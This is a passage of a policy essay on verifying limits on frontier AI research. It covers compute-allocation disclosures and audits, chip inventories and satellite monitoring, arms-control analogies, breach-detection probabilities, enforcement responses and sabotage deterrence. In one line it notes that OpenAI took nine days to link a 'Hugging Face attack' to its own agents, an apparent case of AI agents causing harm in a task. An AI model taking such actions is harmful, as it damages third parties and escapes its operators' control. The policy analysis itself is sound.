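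Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition because it partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. Goodfire is also an awkward case. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

METR is more financially independent. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new donor commitments. The American Conservative objects that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

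A more serious problem is that the companies pick their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied a similar problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

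AI companies could adopt the random assignment and the central fund immediately. Rechecking is harder, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, so the comparison will fit better if Congress passes the kind of law Amodei now proposes, which has embedded evaluators as one of its five elements.

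### Accounting for compute

OpenAI's assessors study how models behave. Enforcing a limit on research also requires knowing how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean propose verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, which would resemble financial accounts but record chip-hours instead of money.

The company first logs every job its chips run, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data and links to any AI agents the job started. For a customer's job, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the company will later train on the result. The log leaves out the text if the customer's terms don't allow the company to keep it.

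Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so the company converts its chip-hours to one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose it spends 60,000 hours on old chips serving customers and 20,000 hours on new chips doing research. Research takes 25% of the unweighted hours. But if each new chip does as much work per hour as three old ones, research takes 60,000 of 120,000 weighted hours, or 50% of the compute. This is why Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

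AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle. The table shows Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure and a second one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities research** | 64% | 19% |
| **Customer work the company later trains on** | 2% | 1% |
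| **Other work for customers** | 19% | 51% |
| **Classifiers that check for misuse** | 4% | 11% |
| **Research that doesn't improve capabilities** | 4% | 11% |
| **Idle** | 7% | 7% |

Every two weeks, say, the company would publish these shares, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the research that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled project among the 30 would be 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45% in one report and 97% over six. These figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

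An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown gives companies a strong reason to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to deceive the auditor.

If the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15%, the cap in Larsen and Dean's main estimate, could be using 21% for research, 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using at most 15.9%. Nobody has yet tried this kind of auditing on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

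Larsen and Dean also want false reports to carry serious consequences. Companies could start by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings. A chief executive who is liable for the numbers will want to be sure of them, so the company would probably check them thoroughly before the auditor arrived. That might uncover a team that was hiding research from its own management, but it wouldn't help if the chief executive was involved.

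Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on what goes into AI research requires verifying how companies use their compute, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. A company can get around almost any rule by breaking it on chips nobody is watching, so an auditor has to confirm that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no others.

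A waiting period shows why he thinks this. Auditors would have to know about all the company's chips and check that none of them runs the restricted model for an internal job. They would also have to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, since the company might do its research through its own public service. Even a rule that only requires safeguards has this problem, because a company could turn the safeguards off somewhere out of sight. The exception is a rule so extreme that all the chips must be shut down, because any running chip would then be a breach.

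Lifland has another reason for measuring research and not just large training runs. If a company delays a run but keeps improving its algorithms, progress may jump when the run goes ahead, and somebody could steal the improvements before then. He describes his confidence in these arguments as medium. The argument about hidden chips is hard to fault if the company intends to cheat, but a rougher audit may be enough at first if companies mostly want reassurance, as in an assurance game.

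### What a rival government can see

A government that won't let foreign inspectors into its laboratories may still let them count its chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is easier to verify than algorithms or ideas because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it for frontier AI. Compute is also contested, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. A Chinese official may reasonably suspect that the United States would soon use a list of Chinese data centres to choose targets for sanctions.

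| Method | What it can show | What secrets it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventories** | How many chips a party has, and where | Locations and size of data centres, perhaps military ones | Partly: makers have sales records, but there is no international register |
| **Satellite and power data** | Large sites and their rough capacity | Little from pictures, more from power records | Yes, for large sites |
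| **Inspections** | Whether declared chips are present, and what their logs contain | Possibly model weights, code and customer data | Not for AI; routine for nuclear material |
| **Features built into chips** | A chip's location or the software it runs | Little if they work properly, a lot if they have a hidden flaw | Partly |
| **Devices attached to chips** | Whether a data centre's work matches its declared use | Little, by design | No, only designs and early research |
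| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden projects and orders to deceive | Whatever the insider knows | Yes, with legal protection in some places |

Random checks make an inventory hard to falsify. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips at a site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 serial numbers picked at random from the list has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But this check can't detect chips that were never listed. Inventories therefore work best if they begin at the factory, which is practical because few companies can make the most advanced chips. They work less well for chips sold years before the agreement.

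Satellites can help to find undeclared chips if there are enough of them in one place. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres from pictures of their cooling equipment and from public permits. A strict limit on training compute is much harder to monitor by satellite than a loose one. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand of them could carry out 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows, in 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, the thousand would draw 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A run 500 times as large would keep 100,000 chips busy for almost five months and draw 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide.

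Even a perfect picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The chips could provide some of this information. Some Nvidia chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they run. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to a coded message from a server. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending the message, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

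Such features depend on trust in whoever made the chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Americans would presumably also distrust a Chinese chip.

One way around this is to leave the chips alone and monitor the data going in and out of them. A device on the data centre's cables records a sealed fingerprint of the traffic. The inspector then picks some of the recorded jobs at random, and a computer that both sides control repeats them and checks that the results match. The inspector learns whether the declared work was the real work, but doesn't see the model. The amount of traffic is also useful evidence. A million tokens of text take up about two megabytes, so a data centre that just serves customers needs only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside, whereas chips training a large model together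 have to exchange far more data.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a working paper that offers a first, high-level design for fitting such a system to existing data centres. It invites readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. The design also doesn't cover data centres that the inspectors don't know about. Other researchers are trying to prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that a training run followed its declared plan, but they too have many problems left to solve.

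People can reveal what instruments miss. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of telling someone outside, the chance of at least one leak is 18% a month and 70% over six months. If each person's monthly chance is one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one leak falls to 2% a month.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the lower figure can be right. The convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a breach, but the first senior insider to tell them about the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not defect until 1989. Employees of American AI companies risk far less than Soviet scientists did, but they can lose their jobs. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety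 researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the firings may have a chilling effect whether or not they were justified.

### Inspection without a treaty

Governments have already agreed to mutual inspections without a treaty. The Vienna Document, which the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all European states adopted in 1990, is politically binding. Governments last revised it in 2011. Each year, the 57 participating states exchange information about their armed forces. They announce exercises 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops take part, and invite observers if at least 13,000 do.

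A state that suspects an unannounced exercise can demand an inspection. The host has 24 hours to reply and may not refuse, though it can keep the inspectors out of sensitive places. Up to four inspectors may then spend 48 hours in the area. No state has to accept more than three such inspections a year, which together last six days, or 1.6% of the year.

The thresholds encouraged the same behaviour as the naval limits of 1922. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their *Zapad* exercise, 300 fewer than the number that required observers. Western governments thought the true number was tens of thousands higher.

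The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine did this in February 2022, when Russian forces were massing near its border. Russia didn't explain itself and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called. It invaded less than two weeks after the request. The Vienna Document wasn't needed to find the troops, since satellites had shown them for months. But Russia's refusal to explain them was a further warning, because a state that wasn't planning an attack could easily have used the process to reassure its neighbours.

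The United States and China could borrow most of this for AI. They could exchange yearly figures on their compute, announce large training runs in advance and accept a few inspections each. But a data centre can switch from training to serving customers within minutes, whereas an army can't hide a tank division in the 36 hours before inspectors arrive. A short visit would therefore be of little use unless the inspectors could also examine tamper-proof records of the previous months.

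### How long a breach stays hidden

If the other side has a chance *q* of discovering a breach in any one month, independently of the months before, the chance that it has done so after *n* months is

**1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.**

If a breach has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, the probability that it goes undiscovered for six months is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The chance of discovery in that time is therefore about 47%.

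| Chance of discovery each month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Months until the chance reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 14% | 26% | 46% | 45 |
| **10%** | 27% | 47% | 72% | 22 |
| **20%** | 49% | 74% | 93% | 10 |
| **40%** | 78% | 95% | More than 99% | 4.5 |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. In the 10% row, a breach takes ten months to detect on average, but more than a quarter go undetected for over a year.

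Several weak detection methods can be effective in combination. Suppose satellites and chip inventories each have a 10% chance of exposing a breach in a given month, and inspectors and whistleblowers 5% each. If the four are independent, the combined chance is 27% a month and 85% over six months. Often they won't be independent, because a well-hidden site can be missed by satellites, inventories and inspectors alike. If there is a 30% chance that all four methods fail at the site, the chance of discovery over six months drops to 59%, and it never exceeds 70% however long the breach continues.

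Nuclear inspectors compare how long they would take to detect cheating with how long a state would need to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, because a state could quickly make a bomb from either. It allows three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work before it could be used in a bomb.

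For AI, the corresponding time is how long a breach takes to produce a lasting lead. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so four months of forbidden work might well be enough. If the other side had a 10% chance of noticing the breach each month, it would notice within four months only 34% of the time. To have a 90% chance of noticing within four months, it would need a 44% chance each month.

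Governments also need time to confirm a suspected breach and decide how to respond. Suppose one of 100 sites is cheating, and a monitoring method catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. It will flag about six sites, five of them innocent, and a government would want to rule out the false alarms before accusing anyone. If checking the sites and deciding on a response take two months, the first warning has to come within the first two months of a four-month breach for the government to act before it ends. If the chance of detection is 10% a month, that happens 19% of the time. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own logs, took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its agents.

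These numbers, which look bad for any agreement, assume that a cheating country can work at full speed, but monitoring can also slow it down. If satellites and inventories prevent a country from hiding more than a tenth of its chips, a project that would take four months with all of them might take 40 months with the hidden ones. At a 10% monthly chance of detection, the other side would discover the project before it finished in more than 98% of cases. Monitoring that reliably finds large sites could therefore be good enough even if it often misses small ones.

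This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the hidden project finishes after about 17 months instead of 40, and the chance of discovering it in time falls to 84%. If AI models do most of the research and the halving time drops to four months, the project takes about 12 months and the chance falls to about 72%.

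## Raising obligations in steps and responding to breaches

Governments can't yet check most of what happens inside a data centre, so they would struggle to enforce a strict limit on AI today. They can start with duties that are easy to check and tighten them as inspection improves. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which could not be detected that way.

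### Grading by party, capability and time

An arrangement can impose heavier duties on leading developers and states than on the rest. The three steps that Amodei proposed in September, which begin with Anthropic alone, follow this pattern. Lighter duties for followers make an agreement easier to join, but they can't last long in a race. If a leader who is six months ahead slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the lead is gone after a year, and the leader then has no reason to accept a heavier duty.

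Duties can also grow with capability. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government define when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. A threshold suits people with such doubts because it imposes little burden if AI never reaches it. But somebody has to measure capability, and one model's scores can differ widely between tests.

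The remaining option is to tighten duties on fixed dates, starting with disclosure and adding limits later. This doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. Companies can prepare for a fixed date, but it may turn out to be too early or too late.

Whichever method the parties choose, they can get stuck if the next step needs tools that don't exist. Amodei's proposed steps for coordination with China end with a full pause, but The New Indian Express objects that the step before it, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Each step should therefore include work on the tools for the next one.

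### From disclosure to Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a sequence that starts with company disclosures and ends with an international deal. Some of the conditions in this table are inferences from how the steps work.

| Step | What the parties do | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Companies publish how they use their compute | They keep reliable logs, and false reports carry a penalty |
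| **Compute cap** | Companies limit capabilities research | Auditors can catch deliberate cheating, and the main rivals are under the same cap |
| **Pause and talks** | The United States and China declare their compute and stop training new models | Both governments prefer a tie to a race, and each can check that the other's chips aren't training |
| **Plan A** | Training resumes under a shared, rising limit | Both know where nearly all the chips are and can monitor them |

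A company can take the first step without anyone's consent. Larsen and Dean think later legislation would also be faster to write if companies had already tested a disclosure procedure. If a cap provided an extra year, they would use it to put in place either Plan A or the complete halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

A mandatory cap in the United States would have trouble getting enough votes in Congress to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November midterms. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for a cap, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin sees signs of much broader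 support for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, so Congress may be ready to pass those measures even if it isn't ready to pass a cap.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write some of *AI 2040*, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so work on it would have to begin well before a deal.

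Companies would then publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret. Each country would regulate its own companies, and both governments would raise the capability limit together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at models about as good as the best human experts and have these models work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them.

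Plan A lets capability rise because its authors doubt that any deal will last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of them, reports another's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is 6.7% a year, and a deal has a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 25% chance of lasting twenty. Better algorithms and hidden chips also make a long halt harder to police. If the deal is likely to end, the parties should learn as much as they can about safety while it holds, and they may learn more from capable models than from weak ones. Someone who expects the deal to hold, or who thinks even expert-level models are too dangerous to study, should prefer a halt.

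Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead or how the gains are shared. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. The objection is serious because inspections can convince each side that the other is holding back, but they can't make either side more willing to accept a tie.

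The evidence from 2026 is discouraging on this point. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes Trump adviser David Sacks as saying that China has "already rejected" a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's creators give something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

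Lifland would reverse part of the sequence. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, before it has a deal, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. But the United States' lead would shrink during the talks, and China could gain by prolonging them.

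### Ozone, climate and Iran

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 without limits on chemicals, but they agreed to work towards a protocol with limits, if possible by 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten more years. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996.

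The parties could move so quickly because the protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone. In an agreement between only the United States and China, either country could block a vote, so they would need an automatic formula to lower a limit on training compute. Ozone was also an easier problem because a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

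Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country must submit a more ambitious climate target every five years, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to reach it. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that if countries met all their targets, global emissions in 2035 would be about 15% below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a 35% cut, and limiting it to 1.5°C would take 55%. By the end of September 2025, months after the original deadline, only 60 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

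The agreement has done some good. When it was adopted, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. The 2025 report projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries meet their targets and 2.8°C under current policies, though cheaper solar panels and batteries explain some of the improvement. Countries do tighten their targets, but nothing makes them do so fast enough. Under a similar AI agreement, each developer could announce a slightly stricter limit every year while the risk grew faster than the limits tightened.

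Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had precise limits and a strong penalty, although it was only a political commitment. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that passing a treaty had become practically impossible. An AI treaty would face the same obstacle. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly after a deadly AI accident.

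Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at a purity of at most 3.67%. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If any participant reported a significant breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this "snapback" rule, a veto could restore the sanctions but not block them, so Russia and China couldn't use theirs to protect Iran.

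The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying. Iran exceeded the deal's stockpile limit in July 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%. When the United States tried in 2020 to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, most Security Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

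By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The snapback of UN sanctions took 30 days once someone triggered it, but the Europeans waited more than six years after Iran's first breach to do so, partly because they hoped to save the deal. An automatic penalty in an AI agreement would also need an automatic trigger, such as a missed deadline for admitting inspectors. The penalty should also apply to a party that withdraws, since snapback put no pressure on the United States when it left the Iran deal.

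### Four responses to a suspected breach

A party that suspects a breach can respond in four increasingly severe ways.

| Response | Cost to an innocent suspect | Cost to the party that responds | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query** | A few days of staff time | Almost none | Yes |
| **Inspection** | Some exposed secrets | Staff time, and embarrassment if it finds nothing | Mostly |
| **Loss of shared information or market access** | Lost chips, sales or research | Lost sales, and perhaps retaliation | Yes |
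| **Suspension of its own restraint** | A rival that races | A more dangerous race | No: the new models remain |

Suppose the United States and China have agreed that no developer may spend more than 15% of its compute on capabilities research. China has declared that one data centre is used only to serve customers. American analysts notice that its power use rises and falls in a pattern typical of training. Such patterns often have innocent causes, so they put the chance of a breach at 10%.

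On the first day, the United States asks for an explanation and the site's records within a week. If an honest operator can give a satisfactory answer 90% of the time and a cheat 30% of the time, China's unsatisfactory answer raises the chance of a breach from 10% to 44%. Inspectors arrive on day 10 and spend two weeks checking stored logs. If they catch 80% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest sites, a bad result raises the chance to 93%, and a good one lowers it to 14%. If the United States had imposed sanctions on the first day, it would have had a 90% chance of punishing an innocent operator.

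The inspectors find that the developer has spent 21% of its compute on capabilities research for four months. On day 30 the United States stops exporting chips to the developer and closes American cloud services to it. Incident warnings continue, because cutting them off would endanger both countries. To regain access, the developer has to keep capabilities research at 9% of its compute for the next four months, which makes up for the excess. It loses most of the time it gained, although it keeps what it learned. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna fishing similarly deducts overfishing from later quotas.

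If China refuses to cooperate, the United States can threaten to lift its own cap. Suppose American officials see a 5% chance of catastrophe if only China races and a 10% chance if both do, and they count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and falling behind as a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 8 if the United States keeps its cap (5 from the risk of catastrophe and 3 from falling behind) and 10 if it resumes racing. Lifting the cap would leave it worse off, and China, which can make the same calculation, has little reason to believe the threat. Lifting the cap would make sense only if officials counted falling behind as a loss of more than 5. The threat to resume racing is therefore least credible when it comes from governments that joined because they fear the race.

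A smaller response is more believable. For example, the United States could raise its own cap from 15% to 21% until China returned to 15%. World Trade Organization rules similarly limit a country's retaliation to the damage it has suffered. But if China then rose to 40%, the United States would face the same choice again.

Plan A makes this problem worse because it has both countries build more chips during the deal. If compute doubled every year for four years, a resumed race would start with 16 times as much compute. *Five counterintuitive insights* calls these chips "dry tinder". The proposed solution, which the planners call mutually assured compute destruction, is to put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would go back to smaller agreed stocks at home.

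Destroying the chips would remove some of the danger, because neither side would have the extra chips to race with. But each government would have to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment during a crisis, and Canada and Mongolia would have to accept the risk of a military confrontation. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen himself thinks that building the chips is a good idea only if certain conditions are met, including that the destruction is reliable.

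### The threat of sabotage

A government can also punish a rival for racing without joining the race, by sabotaging the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state expects this and so doesn't try. The paper compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect a devastating counterattack.

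A threat to sabotage a dangerous AI project is more believable than a threat to resume racing, because carrying it out slows the project down. It also doesn't need an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states can only choose whether sabotage follows known rules.

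*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it would be to carry out. Rivals can't easily observe each other's progress. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre that trains a superintelligence looks much like any other. In the case above, American officials estimated a 44% chance of a breach before they sent inspectors. A government without inspection rights that attacked at that point would hit an innocent target more often than not. If it waited for certainty, it might act too late, especially if AI had started to improve itself quickly.

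The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because sabotage rewards whoever strikes early. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate from submarines, so neither side gains much by going first, whereas sabotage works only before the rival succeeds. States would respond by hiding their projects or moving them underground, which would make monitoring harder. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and the country attacked may have nuclear weapons.

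Sabotage is probably more useful in support of an agreement than in place of one. Governments can use inspections to judge when an attack might be justified, and an honest state can use them to show that it isn't. Scher and colleagues combine sabotage with an agreement in this way. The AI Futures Project's fallback for failed talks, Plan B, is harder to defend as deterrence. Westover summarises it as sabotaging China to gain a larger lead and using that lead to work on safety. China would suffer sabotage under Plan B even if it hadn't broken any promise, so the threat could push it to accept a deal but would give it no reason to trust one.

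### Whether soft arrangements lead to binding ones

Supporters of voluntary measures hope they will lead to binding law, while critics fear they will take its place. The 1986 nuclear accident convention is evidence for the supporters' view. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985. The guidelines didn't get the Soviet government to report Chernobyl, but negotiators used them as a starting text for the convention. Wiblin makes a similar case for AI. He expects the willingness to act to grow ten- or a hundredfold after the next shocking incident, and wants people to draft good laws now.

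*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) found evidence that governments accepted more ambitious goals when these weren't binding, and that such goals put pressure on reluctant countries in later talks about binding rules. Non-binding goals worked best when the issue was prominent and governments roughly agreed on the risks. Binding agreements usually did more to change behaviour, but much of their advantage came from intrusive verification, which governments can also attach to a voluntary agreement. AI is now a prominent issue, but Washington and Beijing don't agree on its risks.

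The best evidence for the critics comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019). In its experiments, American voters, environmental activists and government officials were all less likely to seek strict regulation after learning that companies had taken modest voluntary steps. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The public may also gain little from such voluntary steps. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the American chemical industry's voluntary programme reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

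Most of the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, which brings it close to the conditions in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. It doesn't seem to have satisfied the public so far, since Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Officials may be easier to satisfy. Trump, who opposes regulation, has promoted the Accord as an alternative to it.

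Compute disclosures seem more likely to lead to binding limits, because they produce the measurements a limit needs and aren't presented as making AI safe. The timetable also matters. The governments in Vienna named a year for negotiating binding rules, while the Accord sets no date for legislation.

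## Countries and companies that stay outside

A law that caps research at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't bind Moonshot in Beijing or a start-up in a country with no AI law. Whether restraint by some developers achieves anything depends on what the others do in the meantime.

Outsiders catch up while members of an agreement wait, so members may lose their lead and gain only a short delay. But outsiders also train on the answers of members' models, copy methods that members have shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. When members slow down, outsiders have less to learn from and slow down too. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger concerns China, whose developers are the closest rivals to American developers.

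### How far behind China is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimated that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

The lower figure relies mainly on Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The true lead is therefore about two months longer in the author's view, although the headline figures don't include this adjustment.

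The higher figure adds an estimate from the Institute for Progress. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The evidence for the 6.5-month estimate is thin and includes experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

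ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Drafting covers distillation, but also theft, published ideas and cheaper second-hand data, so it may be worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute with better algorithms, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also reach American companies.

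In one of the analysis's two scenarios, the United States limits what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the country to lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. The institute's figures allow a rough check. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. Cutting research from 64% of a company's compute to 15%, as Larsen and Dean propose, gives up about 2.1 doublings, or 6.8 months. That leaves 6.2 months of the compute advantage, or about three if drafting still halves it. The check assumes that Chinese companies don't cut their own research and that past trends hold for research compute alone.

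In the other scenario, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model. Chinese developers then have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap probably stays the same and may even widen. American companies would lose some sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

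That conclusion depends on how much drafting continues. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these figures hold up, a slowdown would take less away from Chinese developers than the analysis assumes. But resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a customer who uses a model to write software can see the code and each step the model takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

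Other estimates from 2026 are broadly similar, but they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in September Mozilla put open-weight models, which anyone can download, three to six months behind the frontier. It suggests the gap could grow to nine months if distillation gets harder. It also reports that the best public American model scores 65 points on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change of method accounts for part of that difference.

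Chinese developers are more optimistic. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos in March, so even if he is right, the gap would be up to nine months.

The figure for open-weight models matters most for people no agreement covers, such as criminal groups, who can download these models whatever their governments have signed. An American slowdown would delay their access to dangerous capabilities only if the companies that publish open-weight models also slowed down.

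### One six-month delay under two assumptions

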